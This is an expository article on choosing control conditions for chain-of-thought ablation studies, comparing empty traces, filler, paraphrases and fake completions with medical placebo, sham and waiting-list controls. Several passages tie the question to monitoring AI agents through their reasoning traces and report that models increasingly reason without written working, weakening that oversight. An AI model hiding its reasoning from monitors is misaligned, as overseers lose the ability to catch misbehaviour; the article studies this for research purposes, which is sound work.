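# Choosing a control condition when measuring what chain-of-thought reasoning contributes

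## What an ablation of written reasoning measures

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Models answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). The chain written for a single problem is a trace. Researchers usually study how much an answer depends on its trace by ablation, an experiment that removes or alters one component of a system to see what it contributed. In one arm of the experiment, the model answers with its own traces. In another, researchers replace the traces with something else, and they compare accuracy between the two arms.

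That other arm is the control condition, which stands in for "without the reasoning". Many controls are possible, including no trace at all, half of the trace, a row of dots, a paraphrase, or the reasoning from a different problem, and they give different results. The choice matters in practice because developers and government testers read traces to catch AI agents that misbehave, and a trace is a poor basis for monitoring if the answer does not depend on it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release, reports that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

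### Tokens, passes and the reasoning block

A language model chooses each token in one forward pass. The text so far enters at the bottom of a stack of layers, each layer works on the output of the layer below, and the top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each position in the text can use information from earlier positions, but only from the layer below. The number of layers does not change with the problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer prompt therefore adds width (more positions computed in parallel) but not depth (more sequential steps).

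A generated token gets round this limit, because it carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word before each reset. Such a person can solve a long problem only by writing down what the next round will need. In symbols, if $x_k$ is the text after $k$ generated tokens, $M$ is the forward pass together with the draw, and $\oplus$ means "append", then

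$$x_{k+1} = x_k \oplus M(x_k).$$

Nothing except the text passes from one round to the next. (Real systems cache earlier computations to save time, but the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the text.)

He and colleagues measured the limit directly by training small transformers to multiply out a string of elements of $A_5$, a set of 60 rotations whose combined effect depends on their order. Without a chain of thought, a model with two layers could follow the running product for about 8 elements, one with four layers for about 30, and one with eight layers for about 110. Four-layer models that wrote down the product after every element were right every time, for strings of up to 128 elements. They did no better than chance when they wrote down only every second product, or fewer. These results agree with a proof in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve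 Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth can, with $T$ written steps, solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve.

"Fixed depth" needs a small caveat for the newest models. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the model's depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". A difference of that size changes the limit set by depth but doesn't remove it.

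Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, write their reasoning trace in a block between an opening and a closing tag, then give the answer. Experimenters can intervene in the block by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's turn and letting the model continue from there. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes planting a hint just after the opening tag, on the premise that the model will continue as if the hint were its own. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a prefill to close the block, because the model under study had no non-reasoning mode that a prompt could switch on. The paper acknowledges that compliance obtained this way is "engineered rather than observed". A prefill is usually off-policy text, which someone else wrote or edited, rather than on-policy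 text, which the model would plausibly have produced in that context.

### The 2023 experiments

Most later work on the subject borrows its tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to know whether a trace faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. They had no independent way to observe the model's real process, so they tried to rule out particular ways a trace could be unfaithful. They cut traces short and planted mistakes in them to see whether the model had settled on its answer beforehand. They replaced traces with dots to see whether the extra computing time alone explained the benefit of a trace, and they paraphrased traces to see whether the exact phrasing encoded hidden information.

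All four tests used the same set-up. The main model was a transformer with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned as a helpful assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of its replies). It answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections: three of school science (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination (LogiQA), a broad set of exam questions (MMLU), a text-completion task (HellaSwag) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). After each question, the assistant's turn began with "Let's think step by step", and the model continued from there. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning traces per problem at temperature 0.8 to keep them varied, and at each step they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the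 probability.

They then elicited the answer in a separate step. In a new user turn, they asked for the single most likely answer, supplied the opening words of the reply as a prefill, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each option as the next token. The model therefore answered in one forward pass, with no room for further reasoning. To run a test, they changed the text in the trace's place and kept this last step the same. They split the traces into sentences to make these changes. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. Each trace was part of the model's ordinary reply, with no separate reasoning block. Reasoning text from current models can run to tens of thousands of words, so a control designed for four sentences may behave quite differently on it.

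### What a trace supplies

In one of their examples, from AQuA, 30% of Huhulians (an invented people) own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The problem is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. In its trace, the model restates the two figures, multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%, and ends by naming option (D). Even this short trace helps the final pass in several ways.

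In a multiple-choice problem that requires multiplying two numbers, the written reasoning contains serial computation, because the model must pick the right numbers before it multiplies them and needs the product before it can choose an option. The text also records facts and intermediate results that every later forward pass can use, whether or not they took many steps to find. Finally, the tokens occupy positions over which the model can compute, even if their content is worthless. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) shows that suitably trained transformers do better on certain problems when given rows of dots, provided that the work splits into parts that can run in parallel. Because the dots only add parallel computation, they cannot replace a chain of dependent steps.

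The trace may also work as a cue. Careful, step-by-step prose could prompt the model to imitate a careful writer and so answer better, whatever the steps contain. Lanham and colleagues mention this possibility only in a footnote, where they cite earlier evidence against it. Still, it seems possible for a trace to help without valid steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved 82% of problems that resembled those in training. The paper rightly adds that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

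Finally, the trace often contains the answer. A model given an answer line such as "The correct answer is choice (D)" can copy the letter and ignore the arithmetic. Lanham and colleagues observed that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) treats the answer line as a confound in its own right and uses two sets of traces to separate its effect from that of the steps. One set keeps the steps but removes the answer line, while the other keeps the correct steps but ends with a wrong answer.

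### Five target quantities

A control that removes the whole trace removes all of this, while a paraphrase removes almost none of it. Before choosing between them, a researcher has to decide exactly which difference the study will estimate, known in statistics as the estimand. There are at least five different estimands in studies of written reasoning.

1. The gain from reasoning in use is the model's accuracy when it may reason, minus its accuracy when it answers directly in whatever way its users would have it do so. This is the figure for someone deciding whether the extra tokens are worth paying for. Cues and answer lines count towards it, because users benefit from them too.

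2. Whether the model can do the task without reasoning depends on the best no-CoT accuracy it can reach, that is, the best accuracy when it must answer without writing any reasoning, over all the ways of asking. Since this is a maximum, one failed attempt proves little.

3. The effect of content is the accuracy with the model's own trace minus the accuracy with text of the same length and format that lacks the trace's content. The researcher has to decide whether the answer line belongs to the content.

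4. The effect of exact wording is the accuracy with the original trace minus the accuracy with the same content in other words.

5. The dependence of one answer on one trace, or on one step of it, is the probability that this particular answer changes when this particular text changes. It concerns changed answers, right or wrong, and so it is not a difference in accuracy.

A study can easily measure one of these and report another. Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, some for the better and some for the worse, as happened with LogiQA in the 2023 tests. A model may also follow its trace closely on a problem that it could have solved without one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so, and notes that existing faithfulness tests do not separate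 the two. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on reading traces, because a model could stop writing out its reasoning unless it needs to do so to solve the problem.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a somewhat different distinction. It calls a trace "sufficient" if it contains enough to determine the answer, and "necessary" if the model uses it rather than going straight from the prompt to the answer. Sufficiency can be checked by reading the trace, but checking necessity requires an intervention. Necessity in this sense is close to the dependence of one answer on one trace, and does not mean that the model would fail without reasoning.

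*State over Tokens* gives a reason to care about the exact wording of written reasoning. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes a sequence of numbers, adds 10 to each before writing it down, and subtracts 10 whenever it uses the number later. The program works correctly, but anyone who took its notes at face value would be wrong about every number.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without written reasoning, as one of two proxies for how well a monitor could follow the model. It finds that this capability rises as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes of architecture. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in AISI's tests, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would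 take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

### The central confound

Suppose that a model scores 80% with its own traces and 30% with some control in their place. The observed drop, $D$, is 50 points. It is tempting to say that the reasoning was worth 50 points, but the control did two things. It took the reasoning away, and it also put the model in front of text that it had rarely or never met, such as a reasoning block full of dots. This gap between the text in an experiment and the text in training and normal use is a distribution shift, and it can lower accuracy by itself. Hence

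$$D = C + S,$$

where $C$ is the loss from the missing reasoning and $S$ is the effect of the unfamiliar situation.

To define the two terms exactly, let $A_0$ be the accuracy the same model would have if it lacked only what the target quantity says to remove and nothing about its situation were strange. Let $A_{\text{own}}$ be the accuracy with its own traces and $A_{\text{control}}$ the accuracy under the control. Then $C = A_{\text{own}} - A_0$ and $S = A_0 - A_{\text{control}}$, which add up to $D$ for any $A_0$. But nobody observes $A_0$. In the example it could be 30%, in which case the reasoning accounts for all 50 points, or 60%, in which case the reasoning accounts for 20 points and the strangeness of the control for 30. A second control adds a second equation but also a second unknown, because the new control is strange in its own way. If both controls remove exactly the same thing,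 the difference between their drops equals the difference between their $S$ terms, but $C$ remains unknown.

$S$ can also be negative, which happens when the control itself helps the model do better than $A_0$. A row of dots may offer useful positions, a borrowed trace may set a careful tone, and a prefilled phrase may get the model to answer in the right format. Small drops can therefore be as misleading as large ones. If $C$ is 20 points and $S$ is −15, the drop is only 5, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses its reasoning.

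Interpretability researchers met this problem earlier. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, studied experiments that overwrite one internal part of a network, for instance with zeros. They divided the resulting damage into "deletion", the loss of the information that the part carried, and "spoofing", which happens when the replacement misleads the rest of the network, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination that never arose in training. They proposed using the constant replacement that does the least damage. Since no constant carries information about the particular input, any extra damage from another constant must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small with a simple task, completing a sentence with the right name. For the median part, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 33.0% as much as the part's average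 value, so most of the damage measured by the older methods was spoofing. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) notes that statisticians independently raised the same objection, that removing a part changes the inputs that everything else receives.

Those percentages may not apply to written reasoning. A network never encounters a zeroed part in training, but it does encounter plenty of odd text, so $S$ may well be smaller for traces. The scoring also differs. Li and Janson measured how far the output moved from the original model's output, so even an improvement counted as damage. Studies of reasoning mostly score against the right answer, so a control can score higher than the original reasoning.

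He and colleagues, who note that drops from erased or shuffled chains are hard to attribute, report a case where $S$ cannot add to the drop. On a string of 128 rotations, their four-layer models without a chain can only guess, with a 1 in 60 chance (0.0167) of being right. When the researchers replaced the chains of chain-trained models with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell from 1 to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Losing the chain's content is enough to reduce accuracy to chance, so it accounts for the whole drop.

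The same paper also contains the opposite case, a task that needs no written reasoning. Models that never had a chain learned to add numbers on a 60-hour clock, where order does not matter, and solved the task perfectly. Yet models trained with a chain also fell to chance at the same length when filler replaced it. The drop would be the same whether these models had never learned the direct method or could have used it but were disrupted by the filler.

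Ordinary benchmarks have no such reference points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.60, to between 0.13 and 0.33. He and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy as what the models can solve without serial computation. But their theorem only sets an upper limit on accuracy without the chain, so an unfamiliar prompt could still lower a model's accuracy well below what it could otherwise achieve without the chain.

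## What medicine learned about placebo, sham and active-placebo controls

Medicine has a similar problem to the unobservable $A_0$. A patient who feels better after taking a drug might have improved because of the drug, because she expected to, or because she would have recovered anyway. To find out, researchers would need to observe the same patient at the same time without the drug but with everything else unchanged. This is impossible, so trials use control groups to approximate it, and researchers have compared several kinds of control group with one another.

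### Matching everything except the cause

The ideal trial compares two interventions that nobody can tell apart, but only one contains the component thought to cause the benefit. If the two groups' outcomes differ, that component is the likely reason. Dworkin, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, describe the usual control for pain drugs as an inert pill that matches the real one in colour, shape, size, taste and odour.

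The control is made to resemble the treatment so that patients, staff or both don't know who received what, which is called blinding. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that the written plan of a randomised trial should cover. Among other things, the plan should explain why the researchers chose their comparator and describe it in enough detail for others to reproduce it. If the trial is blinded, the plan should also explain how the blinding is done and how similar the interventions are.

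Whether a control matches a treatment depends on which cause the trial is testing. An inert pill can isolate the effect of a drug's active ingredient, but not the effect of taking a pill, because both groups take one. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, describe a trial of heat treatment for chronic back pain that isolated the effect of the heat. Surgeons inserted a catheter into the spinal disc of every patient. A technician then connected it to a generator and either delivered the energy or didn't, so even the surgeon did not know which patients had received the treatment. When two treatments, such as a tablet and an injection, cannot be made to look alike, researchers can give every patient both, one real and one fake.

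### No treatment and waiting lists

The simplest control group gets no treatment. It shows how much patients would have improved anyway. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites trials with treated, placebo and untreated arms in which spontaneous variation accounted for 25% to 45% of the treatment effect, depending on the condition. But untreated patients know that they are untreated, so the comparison combines the effect of the treatment with the effect of patients knowing whether they received it.

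Psychotherapy researchers often use a waiting list instead, promising the control group treatment after the trial. According to *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, a waiting list accounts for the natural course of an illness and for regression to the mean (people tend to enrol when they feel worst and then drift back towards their usual state). It does not account for placebo effects, and the wait may itself prolong symptoms.

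Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 trials. Therapy's advantage over the control group was 0.95 standard deviations when that group was on a waiting list and 0.63 when it received usual care. To check whether this gap arose because the waiting-list trials tested better therapies, they also measured how much each group changed during its trial. The therapy groups changed by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, but patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and patients in usual care by 0.64, so most of the gap came from the control groups.

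That still doesn't prove that waiting lists do harm, because usual care is a kind of treatment. The better comparison is between a waiting list and no treatment. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014) combined direct and indirect comparisons from 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The odds of responding were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7), though the difference did not hold after attempts to correct for publication bias. *Control interventions in randomised trials for people with a mental health disorder* (2022), a systematic review by Cochrane, found only one trial that compared the two directly, and it had no usable data.

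Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013) tested the mechanism more directly in a small experiment, *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*. They sent 185 problem drinkers the same personalised feedback about their drinking. They told half that the feedback was the intervention, and the other half that it was information for the meantime and the intervention would follow in four weeks. The groups did not differ overall on the three planned measures. But among people who had already begun to change their habits, those told to wait reported about six more drinks a week than those told they had received the intervention. On a measure added later, 27.6% of the "intervention" group were drinking within safe limits at follow-up, compared with 13.6% of the "waiting" group. These results are suggestive, and they fit an older idea that people on a waiting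 list put off changing until their treatment begins.

Even a real drug can perform worse than usual when it is used as a control. *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice* discusses a trial in which patients received either psilocybin, a psychedelic, or escitalopram, a common antidepressant. The escitalopram group did less well than placebo groups normally do in escitalopram trials, perhaps because the patients had hoped for psilocybin and could tell they had not received it.

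Being put on a waiting list probably makes some patients do worse than they would have done outside the trial. The size of the harm is uncertain and seems to depend on the patient. An untreated group is therefore not automatically a neutral baseline, because withholding a treatment that patients expected is itself an intervention.

### Inert pills and sham procedures

A placebo lets patients in the control group believe they are being treated. In Cochrane's review of mental health trials, patients given placebos did better than patients who were untreated or on a waiting list by 0.37 standard deviations. The difference was 0.49 for psychological placebos and 0.14 for pills, and the confidence interval for pills included zero, so one kind of placebo cannot simply replace another. A placebo-controlled trial aims to remove this benefit from the comparison by giving it to both groups.

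For surgery and other procedures, the equivalent is a sham, which copies the procedure but leaves out the step that supposedly works. Shams are much rarer than placebo pills, partly because many doctors think it unethical to perform a fake procedure on a volunteer. *Quality of Life Assessment in Trials of Revascularization for Chronic Stable Angina* argues that an ineffective procedure in wide use would harm far more people than a sham trial would, and that none of them would have volunteered for a placebo.

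The example in that article is the ORBITA trial, which Al-Lamee and colleagues (2017) reported in *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*. Percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) opens a narrowed artery of the heart, usually by leaving a small mesh tube (a stent) in place. Doctors often use it to relieve stable angina, chest pain that comes on with exertion. Patients commonly report feeling better afterwards, and earlier trials had found that PCI reduces angina, but the patients in all of those trials knew whether they had had the procedure.

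ORBITA enrolled 230 patients at five British sites, each with a single artery narrowed by at least 70%. Over six weeks, cardiologists intensified the patients' angina drug treatment by telephone. The patients then took a treadmill test, filled in symptom questionnaires and had an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. In the catheter laboratory, every patient had the artery imaging and pressure measurements that precede a stent. After these measurements, the researchers randomly assigned 105 patients to PCI and 95 to a placebo procedure that ended without a stent. Neither the patients nor the medical team outside the laboratory knew who had a stent.

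Six weeks later, the patients repeated the tests. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the PCI group could exercise for 28 seconds longer than before, and the sham group for 12 seconds longer. The 16-second difference was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ in quality of life or in how often they had angina. The scan did show a small but significant improvement in blood supply to the heart muscle after PCI, so the stents had a physical effect, but the trial did not detect a difference in how patients felt.

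If the trial had included only the PCI group, readers might have attributed all 28 seconds of improvement to the stent. The sham group improved by 12 seconds without one, but the trial can't show why. Expectation, practice on the treadmill and natural variation could all have contributed, and only a third, untreated arm could have separated expectation from the other two.

The intensive drug treatment in the first trial might have left the stents little to improve, so a second trial, ORBITA-2, took 301 patients off their angina drugs before assigning them to PCI or a sham. *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (2023) reports that the stents relieved angina better than the sham. The drugs may not explain the whole change, because the patients differed too. *Angina e Ensaio ORBITA 2*, a Brazilian commentary, points out that almost a quarter of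 the first trial's patients had no measurable shortage of blood to the heart, whereas the second trial required evidence of one. Even a perfect sham would not have made the two results agree, because the first trial estimated what a stent adds to intensive drug treatment and the second estimated what it does without angina drugs.

### How patients find out

A placebo keeps expectations equal only while patients cannot tell it from the treatment, and side effects often reveal which one they are taking. Holper and Hengartner (2020), in *Comparative efficacy of placebos in short-term antidepressant trials for major depression*, quote a doctor's 1967 remark that patients on the antidepressant amitriptyline had mouths so dry that you could hear their tongues "scraping and clicking about". A doctor who hears this while rating a patient's depression can probably guess which pill the patient is taking.

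Holper and Hengartner reasoned that, if such clues bias the ratings, patients given inert pills should appear to improve less in trials of drugs with obvious side effects. They compared placebo groups from trials of 19 antidepressants and found the least improvement in those from trials of amitriptyline and trazodone, two older and more sedating drugs. The finding is exploratory, and the result for amitriptyline weakened considerably after they adjusted for other ways in which trials had changed over the decades.

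Procedures have the same problem. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, studied a procedure in which a doctor scrapes a little tissue from the lining of the womb to try to make pregnancy more likely. For the sham, the doctor used the same instrument without entering the womb. On a ten-point scale, women rated the pain of the real procedure at 4.5 on average and the sham at 1.4. In the treatment arm, 64% of women correctly guessed which one they had received, compared with 52% in the sham arm.

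Researchers summarize such guesses with a blinding index. Bang's index, one of the two that Lensen and colleagues used, is the share of an arm who guess right minus the share who guess wrong, with "don't know" counting as neither. Zero means successful blinding. In this trial the index was 0.64 − 0.13 = 0.51 in the treatment arm and 0.52 − 0.29 = 0.23 in the sham arm. Yet the researchers found no sign that the two groups behaved differently in ways that might affect their chances of pregnancy. When patients recognize a sham, bias becomes possible, but its size depends on what they do with that knowledge and on how the trial measures success.

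### A placebo group without placebo control

Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, argue that a trial has a placebo group if some patients take a dummy pill, but is placebo-controlled only if patients really don't know which pill they are taking.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that believing one has taken the drug improves the outcome by $E$ points, whether or not the belief is true, and that a fraction $p$ of each group guesses correctly. Then a fraction $p$ of the drug group believes it took the drug, but only $1-p$ of the placebo group does. The difference between the groups therefore contains an extra

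$$pE - (1-p)E = (2p-1)E.$$

With perfect blinding, $p$ is 0.5 and the extra term is zero. If 70% guess correctly, 40% of the effect of belief is counted in the estimate of the drug's effect.

Szigeti and colleagues simulated trials of 230 patients at that rate of correct guessing. When the drug had no effect and only patients' belief about their treatment improved their scores, the usual analysis reported a significant drug effect in 78% of trials, with an average size of 2.91 points. When the drug improved scores by 3 points and belief helped as well, the usual analysis estimated 5.69. They then tried a correction that sorts patients into four groups by what they took and what they guessed, and resamples from those groups so that half of all guesses are correct, as they would be in a perfectly blinded trial. The correction brought the two averages to 0.01 and 3.04, very close to the true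 effects of 0 and 3.

They also applied the correction to a real trial of microdosing, the practice of taking very small doses of psychedelics. Participants prepared their own identical-looking capsules, some of them empty, and coded them so they would not know which they were taking. Even so, 72% of their guesses about what they had taken were correct. In the usual analysis, microdoses improved mood, energy, creativity and two other measures. After the correction, only the effect on energy remained significant, and it was about 40% smaller.

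The correction works so well in the simulations because the guesses there affect the outcome but are never affected by it. In a real trial, a participant who feels better may conclude that she is on the drug. Dworkin and colleagues point out that such a guess, even if correct, is not evidence that blinding has failed.

This problem makes it hard to interpret the results of *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study* (Jureidini, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2023), which reanalysed the study's comparison of the antidepressant fluoxetine with a placebo. Six weeks into treatment, 151 adolescents guessed which pill they were taking, and 62% were right. By week 12, those who had guessed fluoxetine had improved by 27.0 points on a depression scale, against 16.7 points for those who had guessed placebo. The actual pill made far less difference, with improvements of 22.5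 points on fluoxetine and 19.8 on placebo. In a model that included both, guessing fluoxetine was associated with 9.12 points more improvement and taking it with 1.53 points more, an amount compatible with zero. The group that improved most was taking the placebo but had guessed fluoxetine.

Jureidini and colleagues conclude that unblinding may have exaggerated the benefit of the drug. They used the guesses from week 6 because improvement would have influenced these less than guesses made at the end. But six weeks is long enough for some patients to feel better and infer that they are taking the drug. Reported side effects did not predict the guesses, although the original trial recorded side effects poorly, so early improvement is an obvious candidate for what did inform them. It would also explain why the patients who wrongly believed they were on fluoxetine did so well. If improvement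 did shape the guesses, then holding the guess constant also removes part of any effect fluoxetine had. The data cannot show whether improvement influenced the guesses or the guesses influenced improvement. According to Monaghan and colleagues, this ambiguity is one reason the 2010 guideline on reporting trials stopped recommending tests of blinding.

### Active placebos

Since side effects cause the problem, one remedy is to give them to the control group too. An active placebo imitates a drug's noticeable effects without its therapeutic ingredient, for example by drying the mouth as amitriptyline does. Holper and Hengartner cite an earlier analysis in which older antidepressants beat active placebos by 0.17 standard deviations, much less than they beat inert pills. But the two kinds of placebo were tested in different trials, with different patients and methods.

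Comparisons within trials give less clear results. Cochrane's *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* (2023) covers 21 trials, with 1,462 participants, that included both active and inert placebos. If unblinding inflates the apparent effects of drugs, people on active placebos should report better results than people on inert ones. They did, by 0.08 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.20 in favour of active placebos to 0.04 in favour of inert ones. In the five trials with a low risk of bias, the advantage was 0.24 (0.13 to 0.34). A bias of that size would be serious in antidepressant trials, since Cuijpers and colleagues put the drugs' benefit over placebo at about 0.30. But these five were not typical clinical trials, and their results may not carry over to patients.

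*Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials* (Laursen, Broager and colleagues, 2025) is a later and much larger study by some of the same researchers. They started from 123 meta-analyses, covering 1,698 trials, that included both trials with active placebos and trials with inert ones. They compared the two using a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that drugs look better in trials with inert placebos. The average was 0.98, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.24. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of true values across different drugs and conditions, was 0.33 to 2.92. The choice of placebo may therefore matter a great deal in some settings, in either direction, but none of the explanations the researchers tried reliably accounted for the variation.

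An average near zero is therefore not a good reason to ignore the problem. A difference between the two placebos also doesn't prove that unblinding caused it, because a substance chosen for its side effects may also treat the illness, which would make the drug look worse than it is. The Cochrane reviewers rated the active placebos for this risk and for how well they imitated the drug, but neither rating clearly predicted the results. The reviewers did confirm that the active placebos caused noticeable effects, since the odds of reported harms were about three times as high as with inert pills.

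### Do the effects add up?

Subtracting the placebo result from the drug result gives the effect of the drug in people who think they may be taking it. To treat this as the effect of the drug in general, one has to assume additivity: the drug adds the same amount whatever the patient believes. Write $Y_{db}$ for the average improvement, where $d$ is 1 if patients get the drug and $b$ is 1 if they believe that they do. Additivity means that

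$$Y_{11} - Y_{01} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}.$$

The assumption that the effects of drug and belief add together can easily fail. Suppose patients improve by 10 points with both drug and belief, by 8 with either one alone, and by 0 with neither. The drug then adds 2 points for patients with the belief and 8 for those without it. Both numbers are correct, but a trial in which most patients are hopeful would measure an effect close to 2 points.

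The balanced placebo design tests the assumption by filling all four cells. Half of the participants get the drug and half get a placebo. Within each half, the researchers tell some people that they are getting the drug and others that they are not. If the two sides of the equation differ, the effects interact. The design is hard to carry out because researchers must lie to half of the participants, and anyone who secretly receives a drug with obvious effects will soon notice. Cunningham and colleagues mention its use for treatments that people cannot perceive, such as distance healing. Their own experiment filled only two of the cells, since everyone received the feedback. They also recognized that an interaction could arise if people who believe that a document is the treatment read it more carefully. Belief would then work partly through the treatment.

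The same design applies to the confound in reasoning ablations. Let $d$ now stand for whether the trace is present and $b$ for whether the setting is familiar. Ordinary use is $Y_{11}$, and an ablation with a strange control is $Y_{00}$. The unobservable $A_0$ is $Y_{01}$, where the reasoning is gone and nothing else is unusual. But researchers can often run the fourth cell, $Y_{10}$, by keeping the model's own trace and adding whatever is strange about the control, such as a row of dots or an odd prefilled sentence.

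In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Suppose the model scores 70% with its own trace in the strange setting. The strangeness then lowers accuracy by 10 points, and if the effects are additive, the reasoning accounts for the other 40. But they may well not be additive, because a model with a complete trace can copy the answer from it and ignore the surroundings, while the same surroundings might badly disrupt a model that has to work out the answer on the spot. In that case the strangeness accounts for more than 10 points of the drop and the reasoning for fewer than 40. The extra arm therefore helps, but it doesn't make $A_0$ observable.

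### From patients to models

Each kind of medical control has a rough counterpart among the ablations. One ablation, the fake completion, uses a short prefilled text that presents the thinking as already finished.

| Medical control | Nearest reasoning ablation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Direct answer in a mode that the model supports | Cues and format disappear along with the reasoning |
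| Waiting list | Empty trace in a model trained to reason first | The model may do worse than its best direct answer |
| Inert pill | Filler tokens in place of the trace | Looks nothing like reasoning, and may not be inert |
| Sham procedure | Fake completion | Copies the end of the reasoning but not its length |
| Active placebo | Borrowed trace | Its content may mislead the model, or help it |
| One component dropped | Own trace without its answer line, or paraphrased | Measures only the part that is missing |

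The analogy fails in at least three ways, and the first is an advantage for ablations. A patient cannot be both treated and untreated at the same time, so trials compare different people and rely on chance to make the groups similar. An experimenter can run the same model on the same problem under every control, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. Ablations have no equivalent of spontaneous recovery or patients dropping out, and a four-cell design needs only computing time and no deception. Sampled answers vary, so repeated runs are still necessary, but they can show which individual answers depend on the trace, whereas a trial that gives each patient one treatment shows only the average effect.

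The second difference is that blinding can achieve less with a model than with a patient. A good placebo equalises patients' beliefs about what they have received, but a model is sensitive to much more of its context. A trace borrowed from another problem might look entirely natural and still lower accuracy because the model uses the numbers in it. An odd format could also disrupt a model's answers, even if nothing in the model amounts to a suspicion that someone has tampered with the text. It is worth testing whether models detect edited reasoning, but a control that goes undetected may still distort the result. One source of bias in depression trials largely disappears, however, because most ablations score answers against a key instead of relying on a doctor's impression.

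Finally, no text is guaranteed to be inert. *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?* notes that even supposedly inactive placebos can have specific effects, especially on pain. But pharmacologists have chemical reasons to expect little from a sugar pill. We have no such theory for text, and the experiments with dots showed that training can make even meaningless symbols useful. Researchers therefore have to check whether a given filler is inert for each model and each kind of task.

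## Removing the reasoning: non-thinking modes, empty traces and fake completions

The most obvious control is to give the model the same problem and stop it from writing a trace. There are at least five ways to do this, and the same model can score very differently under each. Some methods lower accuracy by putting the model in a more unusual situation, and some raise it by failing to stop the reasoning.

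### Five ways to ask for a direct answer

The simplest method is to tell the model to answer at once. Researchers can do this with any model, including closed models, whose weights are not released. But reasoning models often don't follow instructions about their reasoning block. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) asked models to write their traces under one of eight constraints, such as using capitals, writing in Spanish or avoiding a certain word, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. With instructions alone, the average was 0.078 for Qwen3-32B and 0.029 for OLMo-3.1-32B, two open reasoning models. They did not ask for an empty block, but a model that rarely changes the style of its reasoning on request may not skip the reasoning on request either.

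Some developers train a model both to reason before answering and to answer directly, and let users switch between the two modes. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge the credibility of sources, used three closed models of this kind (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and one open model (Qwen3-32B). Both modes use the same weights, and the model was trained in both, so the effect of unfamiliarity, $S$, should be small. Not every developer offers this choice. OpenAI has a non-reasoning mode for GPT-6 Astra, but *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that the company doesn't make it public because it doesn't consider it worthwhile.

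If a model has no switch for turning off reasoning, researchers can prefill the reasoning block. For an empty trace, they write the opening and closing tags with nothing or a blank line in between, and the model continues with its answer. A fake completion goes between the same tags. Both methods require writing inside the model's turn, which anyone can do with open weights but which a closed model's developer has to permit. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a fake completion only on open models because the researchers had no such access to closed ones.

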